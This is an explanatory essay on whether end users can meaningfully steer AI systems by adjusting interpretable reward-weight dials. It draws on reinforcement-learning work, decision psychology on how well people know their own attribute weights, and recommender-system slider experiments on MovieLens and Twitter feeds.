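# Can End Users Steer an AI's Reward by Editing Interpretable Dials?

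## What does it mean for a user to set an AI's reward?

An AI system that serves many people has to balance competing qualities. A chatbot's answers can be warmer or more exact, a film service can favour novelty or old favourites, and a self-driving car can be quicker or gentler on its passengers. The company that builds the system usually fixes the balance once, for everybody. A dial is a setting that gives the user part of that decision by letting them raise or lower the importance of one named quality in what the system does. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for making ChatGPT more or less warm, and Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built controls that let people re-order their feeds by the values they want to see. Other research extends this control to the numbers that determine what a system learns to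 do.

### The score and its weights

Those numbers belong to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a score. The reward function is the rule that gives behaviour a numerical score. The policy is what the system has learned to do in each situation, and training changes it to make the score as high as possible. Better training does not help if the rule is wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the best conceivable optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

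Their driving example shows why the rule is hard to write. They list what matters on a drive: progress, journey time, collisions, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the experience of passengers, the effects on pedestrians and cyclists, and pollution. Each of these is an attribute, meaning a quality as the system measures it. A chatbot's developers can reward only a measurement of warmth, such as a rating from a second model trained on human judgements, and that measurement may miss what a particular user means by "warmth".

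To compare two drives, or two answers, the system needs a single number, and designers usually get it by adding up:

score = w₁ × attribute 1 + w₂ × attribute 2 + …

Each w is a weight, the number an attribute's score is multiplied by before the scores are added. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) say this linear form is ubiquitous in their field, simple to compute and easy to interpret. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, chose it for a procedure meant to help non-experts write reward functions. They also note that only the proportions between the weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles every option's total score without changing their order, so weights of 3 and 1 are the same setting as 75% and 25%.

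Suppose a chatbot has drafted two answers to a question about a worrying symptom. Answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth. Answer B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy has a weight of 1, and the user controls w, the weight on warmth. A's total is 0.9 + 0.2w and B's is 0.7 + 0.8w, so B's total is higher when w is above 1/3.

| Weight on warmth | Total for A | Total for B | Answer the user sees |
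|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.02 | B |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | B |
| 5 | 1.90 | 4.70 | B |

A user who turns this dial from 0 to 0.3 sees no change in the answer. At 0.4 the answer switches to a different one, and turning the dial further has no effect. After seeing no change up to 0.3, the user could easily conclude that the dial is broken, or turn it much further to force a response. With hundreds of candidate answers, the output would still change in steps, though the steps would be smaller.

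There may also be a compromise that no setting of the weights can select. A third answer, C, might score 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth. It is warmer than A and more accurate than B, so it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But C never has the highest total. It comes closest at the switching point, where A and B both total about 0.97 and C totals about 0.92. De las Heras Molins and colleagues list this as one of the known limits of linear weights, which cannot select outcomes where the front bends inwards.

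If the designers measure warmth from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same two answers score 2 for A and 8 for B, and B overtakes A at a weight of 1/30. A setting of 0.1, which used to favour A, now favours B. Users therefore need to know the scale behind a dial to interpret its setting.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, produced the same effect in training. Their simplest test had three possible actions and two rewards. The software learned a different action under each of three weightings (0.9/0.1, 0.5/0.5 and 0.1/0.9), as intended. When they multiplied the first reward by 20 and left the weights alone, the software learned the action that was best for the first reward under all three weightings, even the one that put 90% of the weight on the second. Designers can prevent this by bringing every attribute to a common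 scale, and the paper offers a method that makes the size of the rewards irrelevant. A user looking at a slider has no way to check whether the designers did either.

Even on a common scale, the effect of a weight depends on how much the available options differ. British government guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety may be very important to the buyer, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get little weight in choosing between them. In the chatbot example, if A and B were equally warm, no setting of the warmth dial would change the result. Results also often do not rise in proportion to weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes an engineer who wants to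 double the average output of a power system and finds that doubling the weight on output may not achieve this.

### Where a dial can act

Weights can enter a system at several points, and a slider on a screen looks the same whichever of them it controls.

The simplest place to apply a user's weights is after the system has produced its options. Re-ranking scores those options with the weights and reorders them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-rank feeds. A language model labels each post for the values it expresses, and the user's weights determine how much each label counts. The effect is immediate, but re-ranking can't add options, so raising the weight on caring won't bring up a caring post if the feed has none.

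A dial can also change the reward itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one such dial. Chatbot training commonly relies on a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. The method breaks that network's internal activity into human-readable features, each with its own weight in the final score. Raising a weight increases the reward for answers in which that feature is active and leaves other answers' scores unchanged. The scores change at once, but the chatbot's behaviour changes only after it is trained on them, which takes time and computing power and yields one policy for all users. In practice, developers control this dial. *One Model for All* (2026) observes that the usual training commits a model to a single average preference chosen by the developer.

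Conditioning avoids the retraining. Developers train one policy that takes the weights as an extra input. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) denotes this policy π(y | x, w), where the answer y depends on the prompt x and the weights w. In the procedure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe, each round of training typically draws a new random set of weights, feeds it to the policy and uses it to compute the score. After training, a user can pick any mixture, even in the middle of a task. However, the policy has to learn how the weights should affect its behaviour, and it may learn this badly, whereas in re-ranking the arithmetic guarantees that a heavier weight counts for more.

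The simplest dial adds an instruction to the text that the model reads. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style" when a user picks a level of warmth, and doesn't mention a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) prints part of the hidden text for "Nerdy", an option on a separate menu of ready-made personalities. The text tells the model to be playful and wise. OpenAI did set a reward for nerdiness during training, but users didn't set it, and it affected conversations with people who had never chosen "Nerdy".

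Instruction and conditioning can look identical in a prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes the weights into the prompt in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A model trained on many such sentences, each paired with a matching reward, has had the chance to learn what 80% should look like, while a model without that training has only its general grasp of English.

Many consumer dials, then, do not edit a reward, but they are still good evidence about users. Whether a warmth slider moves a trained weight or adds a sentence to the prompt, the user has to decide how much warmth matters, translate that into a slider setting and judge what comes back. Consumer dials are poor evidence, however, of how faithfully a system with adjustable reward weights would respond.

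### Four tests of meaningful steering

A dial can fail at several points between the wish and the result. Steering is meaningful when it passes four tests:

1. The user can state the setting.
2. The system follows it.
3. The user can tell that it did.
4. The result is better on reflection, without undue cost to others.

Interface designers have long been concerned with how users choose a setting and check the result. Norman described one gulf between a user's goal and the input that will achieve it, and another between the system's state and the user's understanding of it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) applies both to AI. In specification alignment, the person and the system settle what the system should do, and evaluation alignment helps the person verify and understand the output. The paper adds process alignment between the two, which gives the person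 some control over how the system does the job. Specifying a preference with a dial is harder in one respect than writing a request, because the user has to turn the preference into a position on a scale.

Researchers can measure whether the system follows the setting. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call this controllability, and propose checking whether an attribute rises with its weight by comparing the rankings of the two. They proposed a new measure because a system that ignores the user can score well on a common one in their field. That measure calculates how well the best of a system's behaviours would serve each set of weights, but does not check whether the system produced that behaviour when it received those weights. For language models, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) divides the error into miscalibration and side effects.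 Miscalibration is too much or too little of the change the user asked for. Side effects are changes in qualities the user did not mention, as when a request for harder reading also makes a text more formal.

A capable model can still be hard to steer. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to make an image model reproduce a goal image. The same model had generated the goal image, so it was capable of producing it. Human raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

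The useful measure of whether users can tell that a setting worked is recognisability, which is how often people can pick out a given setting's output when the outputs are unlabelled. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested it by showing people their re-ranked feed beside the ordinary one without saying which was which. Removing the labels is essential because a person who has just moved a slider expects a difference and may see one that is not there.

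A dial can meet all of these criteria and still do harm. Fidji Simo, writing as OpenAI's head of applications in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, imagines being able to edit a husband's traits. It would be tempting to make him always agree, but Simo thinks it is obvious why that would be a bad idea. A setting for constant agreement would be easy to state, and its effects would be easy to recognise. A dial can also harm people other than the user. A passenger who turns up the speed of a self-driving car can endanger pedestrians and cyclists, whose interests Knox and colleagues say the reward function should also reflect.

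### The case for dials and the case against

People want different things from an AI, so any single default will disappoint some of them. Simo put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million, some of whom want blunt, neutral replies while others want empathy and conversation. Hayes and colleagues argue that an engineer who sets the weights in advance has to guess both what the affected people prefer and what the weights will do, and that important decisions should not rest on those guesses. Scoring each attribute separately also makes a decision easier to inspect and correct. If a robot smashes a vase, a single combined score can show only that swerving would have lowered the score by, say, 3.451 points. Separate scores could show that swerving would have made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely, and an owner who thinks a bump would not hurt the dog can then change the weight. Adjustable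 weights also let the system adapt without retraining when people change their minds.

The case against starts from the same difficulty. If an engineer cannot foresee what a weight will do, a user who has a slider but cannot see the scale is even less able to. Shi and Knox note that even experienced practitioners commonly reach their reward functions by trial and error, and still get behaviour that does not match what people prefer. Users can be expected to produce misconfigurations, meaning settings whose results they did not intend or would reject on seeing them. The company picked the attributes, the scales and the range of the slider, but when something goes wrong it can point to a record that the user chose the setting. Hayes and colleagues favour letting people inspect the behaviours that different weights lead to and choose among those, which is not quite a dial but means that nobody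 has to guess what a number will do.

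## Do people know how much each thing matters to them?

To state a setting, a user needs some idea of how much each attribute matters to them. Psychologists have long doubted that people know this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On this view, someone who explains a choice is usually applying a general theory of why people make such choices, and is right only when the theory happens to fit their own case.

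In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Another experiment used attributes closer to those a dial might name. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, including the applicant's looks and academic record. They rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports followed the real effects closely, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who had read only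 a one-line summary of each detail were about as accurate on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. But each woman read only one application, so the researchers could compare only group averages and could not measure any individual's weights.

Earlier researchers had measured individuals' weights, mostly those of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessing shares. The experts said how heavily they relied on each factor, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the experts' judgements by regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and reported serious discrepancies between the stated and the estimated weights. Nisbett and Wilson accepted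 this conclusion but noted that almost every study had also found some agreement, which they called a "lonely outcropping of accuracy". They attributed the agreement to training, since a clinician who has learned that a high score on the schizophrenia scale points to severe illness can state that rule without introspecting.

### Comparing reported weights with choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of 1,144 members of the American public, so training cannot explain the results. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both on nine attributes. Two of these studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and people knew they would have to watch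 the trailer of one they had picked.

Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale from not at all to completely determining their choices. The researchers had asked them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but had not told them they would have to report it. The researchers then used statistical models to estimate the nine weights that best explained each person's 100 choices, and correlated these with the nine weights the person had reported.

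| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. About half the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, based their decisions on a single attribute. Someone who looks only at size gets a perfect correlation just by saying so. Leaving these people out lowers the averages only slightly. A person could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so the results for the three heaviest attributes matter. There the correlation stays high for homes but drops to 0.42 for films, so people choosing films were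 much less accurate about the relative importance of the things they did care about.

Comparing choosers with observers was the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer watched all the choices of one earlier participant and then reported that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy that the choosers never had. The choosers still reported their own weights more accurately, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely reason, but they don't claim to have proved it, since choosers may also have drawn on memories of past decisions that observers couldn't see. A dial needs only a correct report, so it works equally well under either explanation.

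Older studies probably underestimated people's knowledge of how much each attribute matters to them. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone scores each option on every attribute, multiplies the scores by graded weights and adds them up. Only 40% of the people in the new studies did this. The others took shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute, counting every attribute they cared about equally, or noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. Researchers who assume graded weights will misdescribe how these people choose and count their accurate reports as errors. Most of the earlier studies also used small groups of undergraduates. Decision scientists still have low expectations, however. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 of them, the average forecast was a correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty expected 0.32.

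The findings on stockings and on rented homes can both be right, because they concern different kinds of influence. People in the newer studies reported on attributes they had been reading in a table for 100 rounds, while the shoppers in 1977 were influenced by something no one would regard as a reason. A dial names its attribute, so using one is more like the newer studies, although the order of the sliders on a screen could still affect people without their noticing.

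The shortcuts are themselves a problem for dials, because a reward function of the kind described earlier is a weighted sum, and most of these people would have to translate their way of choosing into one. They were only moderately good at describing their own method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

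Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Three factors together explained at most about a quarter of the variation: the method people used to choose, how well the statistical models fitted their choices, and how well they understood the questions. None of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured was a reliable predictor of the rest. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were those who rated themselves as insightful. Asking users how well they know themselves would therefore not help a company identify those fit to set their own weights.

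Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, reached a similar but less encouraging result with their Knowledge of Weights paradigm. It uses conjoint analysis, a market research technique that estimates each person's weights from about a dozen choices, using the whole sample's answers to fill in what one person's answers leave uncertain. Participants chose 14 times among three options described on six attributes, then divided 100% among the attributes to show how much each had counted. In a study of 825 people, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was between 0.48 and 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

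Those figures are much lower than 0.80, but they come from a harder test. Morris and colleagues tested whether a person who cares more about size than about kitchens says so. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether people who gave it more weight than others did also reported giving it more. Knowing that everybody cares about the mortgage doesn't help people do well on that second test. Fourteen choices also give only an imprecise estimate of anyone's weights. When the researchers simulated people who followed their reported weights exactly, the correlations reached only 0.59 to 0.65, so the real participants' correlations were not far below the highest the method could have shown.

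### From past choices to future settings

All these people were describing choices they had already made, but someone setting a dial has to choose weights for results they have not seen yet.

One of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies suggests that people's accounts of what matters to them hold up reasonably well from one day to the next, at least for a familiar kind of choice laid out in the same table each time. The same 239 people chose among homes on two occasions, a day or two apart. The weights they reported the first time correctly predicted 81.5% of their choices the second time, nearly as many as the 83.6% predicted by weights estimated from their earlier choices. Chance would be one in three, though even crude weights would beat that, since some homes were better on most attributes. The reported weights were also more stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions,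 against 0.47 for the estimated weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of that gap to people applying their preferences inconsistently.

But the homes were hypothetical. In another study, Cash and Oppenheimer had 220 people choose among pop songs described by tempo, length, decade, type of artist, how acoustic they were and how easy to dance to. The last choice was among three real songs, which everybody then listened to. Only 40.1% gave their highest rating to the song they had picked from its description, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The others rated their pick 27 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the song they liked best.

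The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately chosen songs that pilot listeners enjoyed about equally, and because the six attributes leave out most of what makes a song good. Participants who knew their own weights better were not significantly more likely to pick correctly. Among those who picked wrongly, participants who knew their weights better made slightly smaller mistakes, but the researchers had not planned to analyse that group alone. Participants also reported their weights less accurately for songs than in the other domains, with an average correlation of 0.39, but they were about as confident, at 78 out of 100.

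The dials on a chatbot or a feed are more like the songs than the homes. A person can know exactly how much they care about "warmth" and still not know whether they will like what the system produces when its measure of warmth goes up. Past choices also reflect habits that some users would want to override with a dial.

A deeper difficulty is that a definite weight may not exist until someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes evidence that people often build their preferences while answering a question about them. In the classic case, the preference reversal, many people offered two bets choose the one with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order, but here they don't. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if two equivalent ways of asking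 produce different orders. Tversky regarded this dependence on the method of asking as perhaps the main evidence that people construct their preferences. Simon (2008) also cites research in which people's preferences changed while they were making a decision.

If that is right, a slider is one more way of asking, and it may produce different weights from a menu, a written request or a choice between two sample answers. The weights need not be arbitrary, though. The people choosing homes reported weights that predicted their choices a day later, which would be unlikely if they had made them up on the spot. Construction probably matters most where people have little experience to draw on, and few people have ever had to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a warmer answer.

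### How the question changes the weight

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options by weighting their attributes, have found that how people are asked for weights can distort their answers. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) surveys several of these effects.

Two of the known errors depend on how the list of attributes is laid out. In splitting bias, an attribute tends to gain total weight when designers divide it into parts. In equalising bias, people tend to drift towards giving everything the same weight. The two can reinforce each other. Suppose a chatbot has dials for accuracy, brevity and warmth, and an unsure user leaves them level, giving each a third of the weight. If the company replaces the warmth dial with separate dials for friendliness and empathy, and the user leaves all four level,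 warmth now gets half the weight even though the user's preferences haven't changed. Level dials are not always a mistake, though, because some people in Morris and colleagues' studies really did choose by counting every attribute they cared about equally.

The most thoroughly measured error concerns range, meaning how far the available options differ on an attribute. Suppose a tenant is comparing flats on rent and size, and a system scores each attribute from 0 for the worst flat on the list to 1 for the best. Rents differ by up to £1,000 a month. The tenant thinks saving £1,000 is worth twice as much as moving from the smallest flat to the largest, so the weights are 2 for rent and 1 for size, and the extra space is worth £500 a month.

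The tenant then gets a new list, with the same range of sizes but with rents that differ by only £100. The cheapest flat still scores 1 for rent and the most expensive still scores 0, but the gap between them is worth a tenth of what it was, so the weight on rent should fall from 2 to 0.2. If the tenant leaves it at 2, the system will rank the smallest flat at the lowest rent above the largest flat at the highest. The tenant would save £100 but lose space they value at £500.

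In experiments, people adjust their weights much less than this. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected results from eight sets of studies. Several of them used an index that is 1 when people adjust fully for range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. The index averaged 0.34 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) and again in later work by Gedenk and Sattler. In a 1976 study, students judged performance from mid-term and final exam marks, and the weight they put on each exam didn't change with the spread of the marks.

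Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they say how important something is, and see no reason to change their answer because one list is unusual. A tenant asked how much rent matters, for example, thinks of rents in general. People who fail to adjust may therefore not be confused. Results from Beattie and Baron, which Monat also describes, fit this account. Range made no difference in five of their six experiments, but it made a substantial difference in the sixth, which used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not connect with anything they knew. But Goldstein found in 1990 that students comparing apartments did adjust their weights when the range of rents changed.

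Swing weighting tries to solve the problem by asking what it would be worth to move from the worst rent on the list to the best, rather than how important rent is. The tenant imagines a flat that is the worst on every attribute and says which one they would improve first. That swing gets 100 points, and the tenant rates the other swings against it. Rent gets 100 and size gets 50 with the first list, while size gets 100 and the £100 saving gets 20 with the second. This produces the correct weights without the tenant having to know anything about scales.

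*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people how much each attribute matters to them. Monat reports that direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index and swing weighting scored 0.62. Questions about explicit trade-offs, such as how much extra rent the larger flat would be worth, scored 0.63 to 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people take account of range to the extent that the question makes them compare differences on one attribute with differences on another. Users can set an ordinary slider labelled with an attribute's name without making that comparison.

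A bad decision is still possible at 0.62. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive, an Accord, is the best on everything except price, and the cheapest, a Cavalier, is the best only on price. The system scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, so a $200 difference in price spans the full 10 points.

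| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

A buyer who adjusts as well as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting still chooses the Cavalier, by a narrow margin. Monat built the example to show the problem at its worst, with a heavy weight on an attribute that barely varies. Monat accepts that in many decisions poor adjustment does not change the outcome.

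Setting a dial is also harder than making a one-off purchase, because the user sets it once and the options then change with every request. Ten draft replies to a question about grief may differ greatly in warmth, while ten replies to a question about train times hardly differ at all. If the system rescales each batch from worst to best, the same setting will give the trivial difference between the train-time replies as much influence as the large difference between the grief replies, and nobody will redo a swing-weighting exercise for each message.

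Monat's remedy is to keep people's weights and change the scale. The buyer decides in advance, from experience rather than the current list, which price would score 0 and which would score 10. If two televisions cost $5,050 and $5,200, a scale based on the best and worst prices on offer scores them 10 and 0. A scale from $4,000 to $6,000 scores them 4.75 and 4, so the small difference in price has a small effect whatever the weight. Most buyers can name a low and a high price for a television, but for a chatbot's warmth, the designers would have to choose the two ends of the scale themselves and show users an example of each.

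## What happened when experimenters gave people dials over recommendations?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as films or posts, for a particular person. Researchers have put dials on these systems for well over a decade, so there is more evidence about them than about dials on any other kind of AI. Users of these dials also have an advantage over someone choosing a song from its description, because they can often turn the dial, look at the new list and turn the dial again.

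### Tuning a film list by eye

MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. It predicts how highly each user would rate each film and recommends the films with the best predictions. Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, added a second term whose influence the user could change:

score = w₁ × predicted rating + w₂ × popularity

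In the version that used popularity, the user decided how far a film's popularity, which is the same for everybody, should override the system's prediction of their own rating. Another version replaced popularity with how recent the film was.

Each participant saw a list of recommendations and buttons that shifted the weights, but no label on the buttons named the attribute. Participants pressed a button, saw the list change and decided whether they liked it better. In a survey, they rated the tuned list much more positively than the original. Their final settings also differed widely, so changing the default would have pleased some and disappointed others.

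Because the buttons had no labels, these people never had to know how much popularity mattered to them, or even that they were adjusting popularity. They skipped the first of the four tests, which is stating a setting, and went straight to judging results. Their success is good evidence for letting people choose among visible outcomes, as Hayes and colleagues recommend, but it is little evidence on whether people can set a dial marked "popularity" to the right number.

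The survey is also slightly weaker evidence because the participants had just adjusted one of the two lists themselves, so they probably recognised it and had some reason to prefer it. Some of the spread in the final settings may be noise, since a person who stops at a list that seems good enough could easily have stopped a click earlier or later.

Users who tune by eye can also miss side effects. A 5% weight on popularity can change a list more than a user might expect, because the films near the top may have very similar predicted ratings. Suppose one film scores 0.96 for predicted rating and 0.2 for popularity, and another scores 0.94 and 0.9. With 5% of the weight on popularity, the first film's total is 0.922 and the second's is 0.938, so the better-known film ranks higher. If the same thing happened in many people's lists, obscure films would appear in fewer of them, and no user would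 notice, because each user sees only one list.

### Nineteen sliders for a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built sliders for Twitter/X and labelled them with 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranged basic human motives in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Caring and equality, for example, sit opposite power and wealth. The researchers renamed several values for lay users, changing "stimulation" to "novelty" and "universal concern" to "equality", and put a definition beside each slider.

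The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user sets each slider between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.25. The posts with the highest weighted totals come first. If tradition is set to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post that scores 1 for tradition ties with a post that scores 4 for personal security. Tied posts stay in the order Twitter gave them.

The researchers compared the model's labels with human ratings of about 4,500 posts. On average, the model's score was 0.95 points away from the human consensus, while an individual human rater was 1.07 points away from the other raters. By that standard, the model judges posts as well as a person does. But the raters also disagreed with each other about which values a post expresses, so even a perfect model of the average reader would give some posts labels that a particular user thinks are wrong.

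The scoring limits what the sliders can do because a post that contradicts a value gets 0, the same score as an unrelated post. Turning tolerance up therefore raises the scores of tolerant posts but can't push an intolerant post below a neutral one. Turning it down lowers the scores of tolerant posts and doesn't change those of intolerant ones.

The scores also measure how strongly a post expresses a value, regardless of its mood. The researchers labelled two examples by hand to show the model what to do. One describes a child shot dead while carrying a white flag, and they gave it 6 for caring, 5 for equality and 3 for tolerance. Those scores are reasonable because the post is a plea on behalf of other people, but a user who turned up all three sliders in the hope of a gentler feed would find posts like this near the top.

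### Could people recognise their own settings?

The first experiment tested one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, then filled in a 57-question survey about their values. In each of four rounds, the system ranked around 270 posts from a participant's feed by one of the values the participant had rated highest. The participant saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 in Twitter's own order, with neither feed labelled, and had to say which contained more content reflecting that value. Participants who were right all four times received a small bonus.

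People chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Just over a third were right in all four rounds, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

How often people recognised a feed varied considerably with the value used to rank it. They recognised feeds ranked by caring or equality about 89% of the time, but the rate was 67% for novelty, 62% for independent actions and 47% for respect, which the researchers defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. The rates for novelty, wealth and respect were not reliably better than guessing, although the novelty figure came from only 18 people and the wealth figure from only 8.

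Some labels may be harder to understand than others. The researchers also suggest that Twitter's ranking already favours certain values. In the ordinary feeds they measured, pleasure and novelty were the two strongest. If most of the posts near the top of a feed are already exciting, ranking them by excitement will change little that a reader can see, so the dial may seem broken.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Everybody saw all 19, but the researchers randomly limited each person to moving one, two, three, four, five or all of them. Participants watched their feed reorder as they worked. The researchers then applied the finished settings to fresh batches of posts, so nobody could pass the test by remembering posts from the adjustment stage. Participants again had to pick out their own feed from an unlabelled pair, four times.

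To check the result, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 other people and replaced Twitter's feed with the same posts in random order. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often people recognised the right feed, assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise it.

| How the system ranked the feed | Compared with | Correct choices | Recognised rather than guessed |
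|---|---|---|---|
| By one value from the survey | Twitter's order | 76.1% | 52% |
| By the user's settings, one slider moved | Twitter's order | 72.6% | 45% |
| By the user's settings, more than one moved | Twitter's order | 61.5% | 23% |
| By the user's settings, one slider available | Random order | 71.1% | 42% |
| By the user's settings, all 19 available | Random order | 69.4% | 39% |

On that assumption, people who had moved several sliders truly recognised their own feed in fewer than one trial in four. The researchers had not planned to compare one slider with several, and they call the comparison exploratory, but the drop in recognition was statistically significant. People who moved many sliders did about as well as people who moved two or three.

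The random-order results suggest that the sliders did not cause all of the drop. People with all 19 sliders chose correctly 61.0% of the time against Twitter's order and 69.4% against random order. The researchers think Twitter's order may already reflect a little of what people asked for, which would make it harder to tell apart from their own feed. The random-order group had only 37 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The random-order test also rules out the possibility that people succeeded only by recognizing Twitter's familiar order and choosing the other feed.

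Neither experiment asked people to distinguish their own feed from one ranked by somebody else's values, which would have been a harder test. Most posts score 0 on any given value, so ranking by almost any set of positive weights brings up posts that express some value, and the researchers found that the re-ranked feeds expressed every group of values more strongly on average. A participant could sometimes have chosen correctly by picking the more earnest of the two feeds, without seeing any difference between values such as caring and responsibility.

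### Is a feed people recognise the feed they want?

Recognition shows that a setting visibly changed the feed in roughly the way its label described. That is an achievement, because for this to happen the definitions, the model's labels and the arithmetic must all work. But a person can recognise the feed they asked for and still dislike it.

The instructions widened this gap. The researchers told people in the second experiment to create the feed that best matched their values, then asked them to identify the feed ranked by their settings. They did not ask which of the two feeds people would rather read. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study is needed to learn whether and when people would choose a value-ranked feed over the ordinary one, since each participant used the sliders in a single session.

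They do report that the order of the re-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. They conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone cannot support that conclusion, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about 0. It shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but whether they changed it towards what people wanted depends on whether people set the sliders well.

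The best evidence on whether people set the sliders to match their values comes from the 47 people who could move all 19. The researchers correlated each person's slider settings with their answers to the values survey. The average correlation was 0.39, and it was positive for 94% of them. So most people moved the sliders in the general direction of their values, but the settings only loosely matched their survey answers.

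A low figure could mean that people misused the sliders, or that they wanted something from Twitter other than a feed that reflected their values. Interviews with 13 more people, who talked aloud as they adjusted the sliders, support the second explanation, at least for some users. One person raised achievement to see more posts about AI. Another raised responsibility and equality to find research on fairness in computing. A third cared about nature but turned its slider down because they expected the topic to attract mostly Twitter users who wanted to "amplify the worst part of it".

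All three had sensible goals, but a psychologist would have misunderstood them from their settings. They used the dials as search tools, choosing whichever value seemed likely to bring up the posts they had in mind. This sometimes worked better than expected, as when the person looking for AI posts also got more from a motivational speaker they liked. But several of the 13 participants said they had trouble predicting how a slider would change the feed.

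If a system only reorders posts, using the "achievement" dial to move AI news up or down does no harm. It would matter much more if a company took the setting as a statement of what the user values and used it elsewhere, for instance to adjust a chatbot's advice about work.

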